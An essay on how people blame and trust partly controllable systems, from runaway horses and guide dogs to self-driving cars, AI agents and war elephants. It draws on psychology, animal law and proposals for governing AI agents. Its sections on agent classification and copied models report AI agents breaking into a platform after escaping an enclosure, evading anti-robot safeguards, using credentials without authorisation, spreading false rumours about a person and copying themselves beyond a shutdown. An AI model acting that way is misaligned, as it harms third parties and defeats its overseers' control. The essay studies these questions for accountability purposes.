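# How people assign blame and grant trust to partly controllable autonomous systems

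## What blame, trust and partial control mean

A partly controllable system is an animal or machine that its handlers can direct and usually stop, but whose every action they cannot predict. Working animals are the oldest example, and recent ones include self-driving cars, diagnostic software and AI agents (AI systems that receive a goal and tools and choose their own steps). When such a system does harm, people have to decide who is at fault and whether to keep using it.

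People's judgments about who is to blame for an accident can differ from their judgments about whether to trust what caused it. Suppose a stable hires out a quiet mare to a visitor for the afternoon. A pheasant startles her on a lane, and she bolts and knocks down a man walking his dog. The rider could not hold her, and the stable trained her and picked her for a beginner, but perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The rider may blame the stable bitterly and still book the same horse next week, while the walker may want her kept off the lanes even though he forgives everyone.

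### Goal, means and the chance to intervene

Controlling such an agent means being able to set its goal, choose how it pursues that goal, and intervene in time. The rider chose the destination, the mare chose where to put her feet, and the rider could stop her only while she responded to the reins.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) grades an AI system's agency by who chooses the goal and the means. Agency is low when a person sets both, moderate when the person sets the goal and the system picks the means, and high when the system picks both. *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a paper by Morris, Maddalon and Miner from NASA's Langley Research Center, instead reserves the word "autonomy" for AI systems whose decision-making people generally cannot interrupt.

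A person may be able to set a system's goal, steer it or stop it in time without being able to do all three. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth. The technician sets the goal and commands the turns, but a radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, so the technician can't keep the vehicle out of a hole it has already reached. A safety driver in a self-driving test car can brake but has no say in how the car steers. The owner of an office tower with a learning lift sets a goal (short waits) and leaves the rest to the software.

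### Cause, blame and liability

Causal responsibility is the judgment that someone or something caused a harm, whether or not they were at fault. Both the mare and the pheasant are causally responsible. Blame is the judgment that someone is at fault and deserves criticism or punishment. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for the harm or suffer a penalty for it.

The law can hold people liable even when nobody thinks they are at fault. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) gives the example of a food plant manager who is held liable for tainted meat although he followed every safety precaution. This is strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness or bad intent. Some laws on animals also impose it. Blame without liability is even more common, because people blame each other for things that courts do not punish, such as rudeness.

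Blame is also narrower than anger or disapproval. People get angry at the weather, and they may call an act "just wrong" without giving a reason. But *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) points out that someone who says "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" has broken a social rule. Blame needs warrant, which consists of facts about what the person caused, intended and could have prevented. So an argument about the mare soon becomes one about what the people at the stable knew.

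### The path model

Malle and colleagues describe blame as the result of a series of questions. An observer notices an event that violates a norm, such as a walker lying injured in a lane, and looks for an agent who caused it. If there is none, the observer may feel anger or sorrow but has no agent to blame. If there is one, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally, and the next question depends on the answer.

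For an intentional act, the agent's reasons determine the degree of blame, so self-defence lowers it and spite raises it. For an unintentional act, observers blame the agent only if they think the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have (capacity). Capacity covers both foreseeing the harm and being physically able to stop it. The beginner on the mare had some duty to the walker but almost no capacity. The stable had a clear duty, and its capacity depends on whether the mare had bolted before. Knowledge can also strengthen a duty, so a stable that knows the mare is afraid of birds has to take special care.

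Many studies show that intention and foreseeability raise blame, but few directly test the effect of obligation, because most experimenters write stories in which the agent obviously had the duty. This gap matters for partly controllable systems, because people often argue about whether the duty lay with the rider or the stable, or with the driver or the carmaker.

It is unclear whether a machine counts as an "agent" on this path. People recognise agency from cues such as self-propelled movement, which a horse and a robot both show. Malle and colleagues add that an agent is eligible for blame only if its role makes it subject to the norm and it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them. Infants fail that test, and a horse presumably does too. Some agents pass it in part, like a 12-year-old who commits murder. An AI agent that can recite the law on theft and then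 empties a bank account does not clearly pass or fail.

If observers rule out the machine as a target of blame, they turn to the people behind it. Those people seldom intended the harm, so blame depends almost entirely on what they could foresee. The stable could foresee that a horse would bolt someday, but not the particular lane and pheasant involved. The path model leaves open how specific the foresight has to be, and much of the dispute over learning machines is about that question.

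### The culpable control model

Alicke starts from control and divides it into three kinds, each a matter of degree:

- *Volitional behaviour control* links mind to behaviour. Did the person act purposely and freely?
- *Causal control* links behaviour to consequence. How much did this act contribute, and would the harm have happened anyway?
- *Volitional outcome control* links mind to consequence. Did the person want the outcome and see it coming?

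A rider who gallops at the walker to hurt him has all three. A rider who gallops for fun and hits him by accident lacks the last. This is the pattern of negligence, and observers then ask whether any reasonable person would have anticipated the collision. A rider on a bolting horse has very little of any of them.

Alicke also considers process control, which concerns how the person came to lose control. A man who locks himself out while an appliance is running cannot get in to stop the fire, but people still blame him for locking himself out. People may similarly blame the parents of a destructive child for how they raised the child. Anyone who hands a task to a horse, a car or a piece of software gives up some control beforehand, so this part of the model probably applies best to partly controllable systems.

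The model's larger claim is that observers' immediate reactions to the people and the outcome bias how they judge control. A bad reaction leads to what Alicke calls blame validation, in which observers exaggerate the disliked person's control or accept weaker evidence. In one experiment, people read about a homeowner who shot a presumed intruder. The victim was either a violent burglar or the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter, there to fetch some clothes. Readers gave the homeowner's two beers and bad mood a larger causal role when the victim was the boyfriend, though he drank the same amount in both stories. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) found that people more often named a speeding driver as the main cause of an accident when he was rushing home to hide cocaine than when he was hiding an anniversary present.

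The two accounts disagree mainly about how much bias shapes blame. Malle and colleagues accept that emotion and motive play a part, but they think the social expectation that people justify their blame keeps it tied to evidence about cause, intention and prevention. Alicke treats bias as central and blame as the default. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman's reply to the path model, proposes that causal reasoning and blame may influence each other over several rounds. The cocaine result fits this proposal better than it fits a strict sequence from cause to blame. If the result carries over to machines, people will see a company they already dislike as a larger cause of its product's accidents.

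This model is also hard to apply to machines. Alicke restricts it to cases where the actor clearly took part and only the blame is in doubt, but when a car steers itself while a person holds the wheel, who acted is also in dispute. The model also doesn't specify how the machine's own choice affects the operator's causal control. Observers could treat that choice as reducing the operator's control, just as a breeze that spreads a fire from a dropped cigarette reduces the smoker's. Or they could treat the machine as a tool in the operator's hand, so that its choice doesn't reduce the operator's control at all.

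### Trust, reliance and calibration

Blame concerns a harm that has already happened, while trust concerns what an agent will do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, and a rider who no longer trusts a horse may still have to ride it home.

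Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and may lead people to rely on it where they should not. Distrust falls short of those capabilities, so people may reject help they could have used. Trust also has to be calibrated to the situation. For example, a mare can deserve full trust in a paddock but little beside a hedge where pheasants might startle her.

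The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard example of too much trust. In June 1995 it was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the cable to its satellite positioning antenna separated about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the change, and it stopped correcting for wind and current. Lookouts later reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

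As an example of too little trust, Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit. This kind of distrust causes no accident to investigate, which may be one reason it attracts less attention than too much trust.

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* erred partly because they did not properly understand that the receiver had a dead-reckoning mode. The National Transportation Safety Board therefore faulted the officers' overreliance and the second officer's inaction, but also the cruise line's poor training and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system.

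### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that learning machines will leave cases in which no such list of culprits would be just. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if he or she had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine somebody always has that control, bar pure accidents. The operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects.
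3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs. Neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do in a given situation, and if it learns by trial and error, mistakes are part of how it works.
4. Therefore nobody has enough control over some of its actions to be justly responsible for them.

He adds that society will not give up such machines, so the gap will widen. In one of his examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, which badly harms a business deal. In another, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child.

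The main reply accepts that nobody could predict the gallop but denies that this excuses everybody. People decided to sell a robot that could invent new gaits, how long to test it near children, and what warnings to give. They can deserve blame for those choices even if they did not foresee the particular collision. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a lift maker may be responsible for selling a lift without proper warning of its dangers. Based on process control, we would also expect ordinary observers to blame people for such choices. Morris and colleagues describe a similar problem with deployers, in which an owner uses an autonomous system without accepting full responsibility for its failures and so shifts the risk onto others. They suggest that policy and liability for irresponsible behaviour can often address this problem.

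The reply does not cover every case. Suppose the maker tested the robot thoroughly, warned the parents, and had no safer design available. Then the maker is not to blame for the earlier choices either, and the case resembles that of the Mars vehicle in its hole, an accident whose cost society shares through taxes and insurance. The central question is how common such cases are, which depends on how much care one can demand of people who release something they know they cannot predict. Separating moral responsibility from liability, which Matthias mostly treats together, also weakens the argument, because strict liability can make a maker pay without any finding that the maker controlled the act.

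All this concerns what would be just, which is separate from what people do, and experimenters have since tested whether people see a gap at all. The opposite failure can also occur, where people blame an operator who barely controlled the system. Madeleine Clare Elish named this operator's position the moral crumple zone.

### What invented stories can show

Much of the evidence on these judgments comes from vignette experiments, in which groups of people read different versions of a short invented story and rate the parties in it. Carro and Lagnado wrote one in which a user's AI system hacks bank accounts. About 160 people recruited online each read one of three versions and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, average blame was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI system. When the user asked only for money and the system chose to hack, the averages were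 50 and 74. When the system also chose the goal, the averages were almost the same, at 49 and 73.

This method is useful because, chance aside, any difference between groups must come from what the experimenter changed. But it is hard to change only one thing at a time. In the second version, the machine chose the means instead of the user, but the user also changed from a thief to someone with an innocent request, so the machine's autonomy may not be the only reason the user was blamed less.

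Vignettes also supply facts that people would have to argue over in a real case. Carro and Lagnado spelled out each party's contribution to minimise ambiguity, but after a real intrusion people may first dispute what the user typed and what the system did unprompted. Giving participants a separate scale for the machine invites them to blame it, even if they would not have thought to do so themselves. And because participants score each party separately, they never have to divide one sum of damages as a jury does.

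Vignettes also leave out feeling. Malle and colleagues give ratings of fictitious behaviour as an example of blame without anger. Alicke cites an experiment in which mock jurors who saw video of the actual murder scene set a lower bar for conviction than those who saw an unrelated scene or no video. Reading a paragraph about a hacked account doesn't create that emotional pressure. Vignettes are therefore better evidence of which facts raise or lower blame than of how much blame a real driver or company will get. They provide little evidence about reliance, because people who read about the mare don't have to ride her again.

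## Working animals and the law on the harm they do

Riders, blind pedestrians and police officers regularly have to decide whether to rely on an animal that nobody fully controls. Suppliers choose calm animals, train and test them, and keep them to work they know, which reduces the uncertainty but can't remove it.

### How people come to trust a working animal

Eakta Jain, a roboticist at the University of Florida, spent a year's sabbatical watching people train horses and learning to ride, as Science News reports in *How understanding horses could inspire more trustworthy robots*. Trainers first teach a young horse to accept leading and brushing, then the saddle and bridle, and then its first few rides. They move on only when the horse shows what they call respect, for instance by matching the handler's pace or turning its ears towards the trainer. New riders learn to read those signals.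 Jain compares a horse that carries its rider home on a foggy night to a fully self-driving car, though even an experienced horse and an experienced rider don't automatically trust each other. Her notes and conversations describe how trainers build trust, but they don't measure how often the horses deserve it.

Guide dog schools breed most of their own dogs, mainly Labradors, golden retrievers and crosses of the two. Volunteers raise the puppies for a year or more, and trainers then work with them in harness for several months. Many dogs drop out, often because they are nervous or easily distracted. The school matches each remaining dog to a blind person by walking speed, strength and surroundings, and the pair then train together. A dog that is reliable with one handler in a market town may do badly with another in a large city.

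A police dog also works with a handler who knows it. In *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*, Lum (2023) argues that trust in an animal teammate depends on being able to predict its responses and interpret its behaviour, which takes frequent practice together. A narcotics dog's handler has to recognise its alert and remember that it comes from instinct and training. Lum also suggests that people get less frustrated with animals than with machines because they expect less of animals and understand their limits better. Lum bases this argument on earlier research, not a new experiment, but it would explain why trust in animals is often well calibrated.

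Courts sometimes have to decide how much testing is enough to rely on a working animal. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered when a sniffer dog's alert gives police sufficient reason to search a truck. Florida's highest court had required the dog's field record, including its false alerts. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that good results in a proper certification or training programme can be enough, though the defendant may contest them. The justices reasoned that field records can mislead, because a dog that alerts to a truck with no drugs in it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier.

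### Why guide dogs learn to refuse

Guide dogs also learn to disobey unsafe commands, a skill trainers call intelligent disobedience. The blind handler chooses the route, listens to the traffic and says "forward" at the kerb. The dog normally goes, but if a car is coming, it has to stay put or block the handler's way.

Trainers first teach the dog to obey, then stage dangers to teach it when to refuse. A colleague drives a car across the dog's path just as the trainer gives the command to move, and the trainer praises the dog for holding back. They repeat this with other hazards, such as platform edges, until the dog refuses without a cue.

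A guide dog can refuse a command, but the handler chooses the destination. The dog refuses by stopping, so an unnecessary refusal usually delays the handler by a few seconds. The handler can then listen, feel ahead with a foot, and repeat the command or choose another way. But he has to trust the dog most when he can't tell why it has disobeyed. If a nervous dog stopped for every parked van, he would soon learn to ignore it. Science News mentions that self-driving cars must also stop before an obstacle, even if a person tells them to go on.

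### What the law asks of owners

As early as the Twelve Tables, in the fifth century BC, Roman law let the owner of a domestic animal that had caused damage either pay for the damage or hand the animal over to the victim. This limited the owner's loss to the value of the animal. Roman jurists explained that an animal has no reason and so can't commit a wrong, which meant that the victim could bring a claim without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Liability followed the animal, so if an ox gored someone and was then sold, the buyer became liable.

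This rule did not apply to wild animals. A captive bear that escaped no longer belonged to anyone, so the jurist Ulpian concluded that its victim could not sue the former owner under it. Roman magistrates partly addressed this with an edict penalising people who kept animals such as wolves, bears and lions where the public passed.

English common law instead based liability on what the owner knew. Under the scienter rule (Latin for "knowingly"), the owner of a horse or dog is strictly liable for an injury if he knew that the particular animal had a dangerous tendency unusual in its kind. Otherwise, the victim generally has to prove negligence. Keeping an ordinary horse is useful and mostly harmless, so neighbours have to accept the risk, but someone who keeps a known biter exposes them to a larger one. A lunge or a snap can be enough to warn the owner, so the saying that every dog gets one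 free bite is misleading.

Courts hold the owner of an animal from a wild species liable for the harm it does, whether or not the owner knew it was dangerous. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured the woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because elephants as a class count as dangerous. Classifying animals by species means courts don't have to assess each animal's temperament. It also makes people who expose others to an unusual danger for their own purposes pay for the harm, though it is harsh on the keeper of a tame elephant.

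England's Animals Act 1971 replaced the common-law rules, and it can make liability strict even for an ordinary horse. In *Mirvahedi v Henley* (2003), something unknown frightened several horses, which broke out of their field and hit a car on a main road. Their keepers had not been careless, but the House of Lords held them liable by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that horses behave dangerously when they panic and that keepers know this, and it did not require the keepers to have foreseen the particular fright. Matthias's argument about learning machines assumes that someone must know more than that to be justly held responsible. In England, the stable in the mare's case might likewise have to pay the injured walker even if nobody did anything wrong.

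In *Pouring New Wine into Old Skins*, Keating suggests strict liability for self-driving cars, modelled on the old rule that made owners pay for the damage their straying animals did to a neighbour's land. He argues that because a car has no moral agency, responsibility for the harm it does must be traced through it to another party.

### Who could have prevented it most cheaply

When a rider is injured, both sides may have been able to prevent the accident. *Horse Cases, the Cheapest Cost Avoider Rule* (Barabander, 2021) argues that in such cases American courts put the loss on whoever could have taken precautions most efficiently.

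In *Conn v. Hunsberger*, a stable recommended a horse as safe to a customer who had never ridden it. The horse kicked violently and ran off. The court ordered a new trial in the rider's favour because the stable had not taken proper care to find out what the horse was like. In *Hale v. O'Neill*, the owner gave no warning about a horse that bolted and swerved, but the rider lost. He had ridden it six times and knew that it bolted and that he found it hard to control when it did.

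To illustrate the test, suppose the mare throws a rider once in 1,000 hires and the average injury costs £40,000. The expected loss is then £40 per hire. The stable knows that she bolts, but not how well a given customer can hold her.

| | New rider | Rider who has seen her bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injury cost per hire | £40 | £40 |
| Stable's precaution: watch the rider in the paddock first | £15 | £15 |
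| Rider's precaution | £60 (pay a trainer to test the mare) | £2 (ask for another horse) |
| Cheapest cost avoider | Stable | Rider |

If the new rider has to bear the loss, she won't spend £60 to avoid a £40 risk, so the accidents continue. The stable will spend £15 to prevent them if it has to bear the loss instead. The experienced rider already knows the mare's habits and her own skill, so she can prevent the accident for almost nothing.

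When both sides know the same amount, Barabander looks at which had more control. He infers this rule from the results of the cases, but the judges did not make such comparisons. They wrote about warnings, knowledge and the rider's own neglect. The court in *Conn* came closest when it said that investigating its horses was "no heavy burden" for a stable. The results also fit a simpler principle, that people can't complain of a risk they knowingly accepted.

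Barabander then applies the test to cars that, at least in certain conditions, drive themselves without needing a human to take over. The manufacturer has the test results and can change the software, while the passenger usually knows little about either. Even a passenger who has watched the car swerve on six earlier trips has less control than the rider in *Hale*, who had reins. The passenger can only refuse to get in, whereas the manufacturer can correct the fault in every car it has sold. Barabander concludes that the manufacturer will almost always be the cheapest cost avoider, while in horse cases liability shifts between owner and rider. The comparison covers riders and passengers but not the walker in the lane.

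Barabander assumes that the comparison with horses is reasonable. King (2018) defends it in *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, arguing that horses are a better precedent than lifts, autopilots or human drivers. Unlike a lift, a horse and a self-driving car both interpret their surroundings, and both can do something dangerous because they have misread them. King expects courts to settle these cases by analogy before legislators address them, so the choice of precedent matters.

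### Are robots like animals?

Darling (2022), in *The New Breed*, argues more broadly for comparing robots with animals, which have long worked for people without being copies of them. People who compare robots with humans expect the robots to replace them or turn on them, as in *Frankenstein*. Darling describes how a team in Perth coordinates and monitors driverless trucks that carry iron ore almost 1,000 miles away, at Pilbara in Western Australia. The comparison with animals also affects blame, because a stable can't avoid a claim by arguing that the horse chose to bolt.

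In 2009, Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domestic animal is. They later suggested bans or restrictions for dangerous robots, modelled on those for dangerous dogs. But animal law includes both negligence and strict liability, so the analogy alone does not settle which should apply to a robot's owner.

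Johnson and Verdicchio, in *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (2018), agree that makers and owners should answer for their robots but reject the comparison with animals. They argue that an animal's owner trains something that nature supplied, whereas robots are entirely human creations. Engineers understand the circuits, programmers write the instructions, and even a robot that learns depends on the people who set it up and train it. Johnson and Verdicchio would therefore treat a robot as a somewhat unpredictable manufactured product.

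The legal philosopher John Danaher defended the analogy between robots and animals in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He points out that the law already holds people liable for autonomous animals, so a robot's autonomy need not excuse its maker. He also doubts the contrast between natural animals and designed robots. People have bred domestic animals for many generations, and robot designers work with materials and techniques that they inherited. Designers also don't fully understand their robots, which large teams assemble from existing parts and sometimes from opaque software. Danaher adds that understanding how something works doesn't automatically make a person responsible for it. Scientists have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but nobody holds them responsible for what the worms do.

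Danaher seems right about knowledge, particularly for systems that learn much of their behaviour in training. The worm example is weaker, because the scientists did not send the worms out to work for them. Another of his examples arguably supports Johnson and Verdicchio. The neuroscientist José Delgado implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and stopped it by radio as it charged at him. Nobody requires owners to implant such devices in their animals, and Danaher thinks the main reason is that it would be cruel. If robots can't suffer, that is no reason to exempt their makers, and the law can require an off switch in every robot.

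Animals also have no manufacturer, so the analogy doesn't help a court choose between the company that built a machine and the person who used it, though it does show why the machine's autonomy excuses nobody. A similar problem arose in August 2026, when the federal appeals court for the western United States held that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Techdirt described identifying that person as the hard part.

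### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

In 2026 Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center proposed sorting AI agents as if they were canines. The scheme has two scales, danger and "domesticity", which together give four types. Weinstock explained it in a Harvard interview, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*.

| Type | Danger | Clear owner? | Example |
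|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | An Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline didn't want to honour |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | AI systems that a military uses |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock defines domesticity as an agent's relationship to a responsible party "or how much you can control" it, but an agent can have one without the other. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* uses the agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 as an example of wolves. But those agents belonged to OpenAI, so by ownership they were escaped pit bulls. The statistician Kaiser Fung (2026), in *AI dog collars*, also rejects the idea that they were beyond control, because developers can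 shackle their agents if they choose. That conclusion is too quick, since the agents got out of an enclosure that OpenAI had set up to hold them. Whether the agents could be controlled does not affect the question of liability, however, because their owner was known.

The group has since developed the idea into a legal proposal, *Charter of the AI Forest*, by Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and others. Its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). Agents with an owner would carry a digital collar, a record of what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. Agents without an identifiable owner could incorporate, which would give them a legal identity, but they would then need assets or insurance before they could use the open network. Boddy and colleagues expect that some of these agents would choose to incorporate to get access, much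 as wolves supposedly domesticated themselves at the edge of villages.

That expectation depends on websites being able to keep other agents out, because an agent that can pass for a human visitor has little reason to incorporate. Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* reports that researchers have already found agents trying to get around anti-robot safeguards and using credentials without authorisation.

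### The medieval precedent

The proposal takes its name from England's Charter of the Forest of 1217. According to the abstract, the Charter and accompanying laws sorted canines by domesticity and danger and had a remedy for each kind. The Charter itself gives this limited support. It does not mention foxes or wolves, and its clause on dogs deals with "lawing", in which officials cut three claws from a dog's forefoot so that it could not chase the king's deer. An owner whose dog still had its claws paid three shillings. The rule covered dangerous dogs with known owners, but it protected deer rather than people.

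The claim that medieval England eliminated its wolves is sound. In 1281, for example, Edward I commissioned Peter Corbet to destroy them in several western counties. The claim that people "tolerated" foxes is less accurate, because kings licensed landowners to hunt them. A better precedent would be King Alfred's laws, from the late ninth century, which charged a dog's owner six shillings for its first bite, twelve for the second and thirty for the third if he still kept it. This evidence weakens the suggestion that a complete system of this kind has already been tried, though it doesn't settle whether the proposal would work for software.

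### What the owner of a copied model controls

A dog has one body and usually one keeper, while many people can run copies of the same AI model at once. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. A programmer retrains a copy to be less cautious. A shopkeeper then runs that copy on a rented server, gives it a bank login and tells it to increase sales, and it defrauds a customer. Each of them controlled something different:

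- The company shaped the model's general behaviour and decided how to test it. After release it can't correct or stop the copies.
- The programmer changed how one version behaves, but did not choose its task.
- The shopkeeper set the goal, supplied the login and can switch off the server, unless the agent has already copied itself elsewhere.

The shopkeeper comes closest to a dog's keeper but, like the customer in *Conn*, may know least about how the copy behaves. The cheapest cost avoider test might therefore place liability on different parties for different faults. The company could most cheaply correct a flaw that every copy shares, while the shopkeeper could most cheaply withhold the bank login. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that liability for such harms need not fall on a single party, because tort law has long had ways to divide it among several.

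It makes more sense to classify each copy of an open model in use than the model as a whole, because a copy such as the shopkeeper's has a clear owner even if the model does not. Harvard Magazine treats all the copies as one animal, classing a widely copied open model as a fox because no single organisation runs every version. Classifying each copy can still be difficult, since agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and a "single" agent often consists of several instances running on different models (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). Joseph adds that the harm may come from a swarm of low-risk agents, with no single act, like a dog's bite, to investigate.

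A collar would have to identify the model, the copy and the person running it, and the programmer would have to be unable to remove it. Fung wonders what a collar achieves once the harm is done. It can't undo the fraud, but the customer could use it to find out whom to sue, and a bank could refuse agents that lack one. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a register of AI agents for similar reasons, and he also wants money to be available to settle claims.

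Roman law let an owner surrender an ox that had done harm, which deprived the owner of property, compensated the victim and took the animal away from a keeper who could not manage it. Surrendering the agent would achieve very little, because the shopkeeper could hand over one copy and keep using another.

If nobody is responsible for an agent, the remaining options are to stop it or to compensate its victims. Joseph explains that stopping it requires tracing the harm to the agent, locating the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for that hardware, and having a way to force a shutdown. That may be impossible if the agent runs on hijacked computers or in a country that won't cooperate.

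Incorporating AI agents is meant to ensure that there is money to compensate victims. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) takes up the historian Yuval Noah Harari's question of what anyone could do to an agent with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Compulsory assets or insurance would address the lack of money. But Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, she writes, nonhuman legal persons such as companies and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An ownerless agent has no such officeholder. Arbel and colleagues avoid this difficulty by proposing human-owned companies for AI agents, but someone would have to volunteer to take ownership of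 an ownerless agent. Weinstock suggests industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds, which would pay victims even if no one volunteered.

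## War elephants and autonomous weapons

Ancient generals wanted an animal that would terrify and trample people, unlike stables and guide dog schools, which pick calm animals to minimize accidents. The generals took elephants into battle knowing that a panicking one might trample their own men. The war elephant is therefore a close ancient parallel to an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets after launch without further human input.

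### Elephants that turned on their own side

In about 266 BC King Antigonus Gonatas of Macedon besieged the Greek city of Megara. Polyaenus, a Greek writing some four centuries later, reports that the defenders smeared pigs with pitch, set them alight and drove them at the elephants, which fled in all directions. Antigonus then ordered his trainers to keep pigs among the elephants so that the elephants would get used to the noise. Guide dog trainers stage dangers for the same purpose, but Antigonus learned only in battle that pigs could frighten his elephants.

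Alexander the Great faced large numbers of elephants in 326 BC, when he fought the Indian king Porus at the river Hydaspes. In Arrian's *Anabasis of Alexander*, the elephants at first charged the Macedonian infantry wherever they had room to turn, and broke its dense ranks. But Alexander's cavalry then drove the Indian horsemen back among the elephants until everyone was packed into a narrow space. By then javelins had killed most of the drivers. Wounded and driverless elephants trampled soldiers on both sides, and the Indians suffered more because the Macedonians had open ground to retreat into. Arrian attributes this to pain, crowding and the loss of the drivers, and doesn't blame anyone.

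At the Metaurus in 207 BC, the Romans defeated Hannibal's brother Hasdrubal. The Roman historian Livy writes that Hasdrubal's elephant drivers carried a chisel and a mallet. If an elephant ran wild among its own troops, the driver killed it by setting the chisel where the head joins the neck and striking as hard as he could. Livy adds that the drivers killed more elephants that day than the Romans did. The history site Weapons and Warfare, which calls fielding elephants "something of a gamble", credits Hasdrubal with the chisel-and-mallet precaution.

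The chisel let the driver stop the elephant, but only by killing it. He also had to be alive and still on the animal's neck to use it. At the Hydaspes it would have been little use, because the Macedonians had killed most of the drivers before the worst of the trampling.

### Why armies took the risk, and why many stopped

Elephants worked best against people and horses that had never faced them. At Heraclea in 280 BC, King Pyrrhus of Epirus brought 20 of them against the Romans, whose horses bolted with their riders, as Roos recounts for History.com. In 255 BC, the Romans lost so badly to a Carthaginian army with elephants that they avoided battle for several years, according to another Weapons and Warfare article. A general who expected results like these could reasonably accept some danger to his own infantry.

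Roos argues that elephants ended Alexander's conquests, because his soldiers had heard that Indian kings farther east had 6,000 of them. The elephants were probably only part of the reason. The soldiers had also heard of 200,000 infantry and thousands of chariots, and they had been marching for eight years.

The History Herald is more sceptical of their military worth. Most of Hannibal's elephants died of cold during his first winter in Italy, and he won at Lake Trasimene and Cannae without any. The site even doubts that he had 80 elephants at Zama in 202 BC, as Polybius and Livy report. It argues that if Carthage had owned so many, it would have sent a large contingent against the Roman general Scipio earlier. That is a guess about what a sensible government would have done, and it has to outweigh the accounts of two ancient historians. Cannae, Hannibal's greatest victory, is better evidence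 that elephants had limited military worth.

Opponents also learned how to counter elephants. In the traditional account of Zama, Scipio left lanes between his units for the elephants to run through, and some of them turned back into Hannibal's own cavalry. Keeping elephants was expensive and took skills that few armies had. The Romans captured about 140 at Panormus in 250 BC, most of them without their drivers. They had no use for animals they didn't know how to handle, and killed them in the circus for entertainment. The Romans later used elephants occasionally and then gave them up. Kingdoms in India and Southeast Asia, which had elephants and drivers nearby, kept using them for many centuries more.

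### Does a handler's expertise amount to control?

In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) argue that this history is a guide to controlling AI in combat. Two of them work for the defence contractor ASRC Federal and the third for the US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. US policy calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, which doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Under the Defense Department's directive, quoted by Heller (2023), a weapon that chooses its own targets once activated is autonomous even if an operator can override it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds wide agreement that justified warfare needs "context-appropriate human judgment", and growing agreement that people may exercise it before they deploy the weapon.

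Feldman and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. Nobody could dictate an elephant's every step, but its driver, or mahout, knew its habits and could direct it.
2. People accepted that this expertise gave the handler appropriate control, even over a dangerous animal.
3. Training makes AI models less unpredictable without making them fully predictable, just as it does with animals.
4. Specialists who know a model's habits could therefore have appropriate control over combat AI.

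They want teams of operators, helped by other AI systems, to watch several models at once and switch or disable any that misbehave.

The second step is the weakest. The evidence given for it is the scienter rule, but that rule determines who pays when control fails, and an owner can be liable even for a bull that nobody could have controlled.

An episode from 1023 supports them better. Saboteurs working for an Indian raja drugged the water of the elephants belonging to Mahmud of Ghazni, who ruled an empire centred on modern Afghanistan. The elephants rampaged through his camp and Mahmud ordered his men to kill them, but the mahouts, who were expert handlers, regained enough control to lead them into the forest to recover. At the Hydaspes, by contrast, the enemy killed the mahouts.

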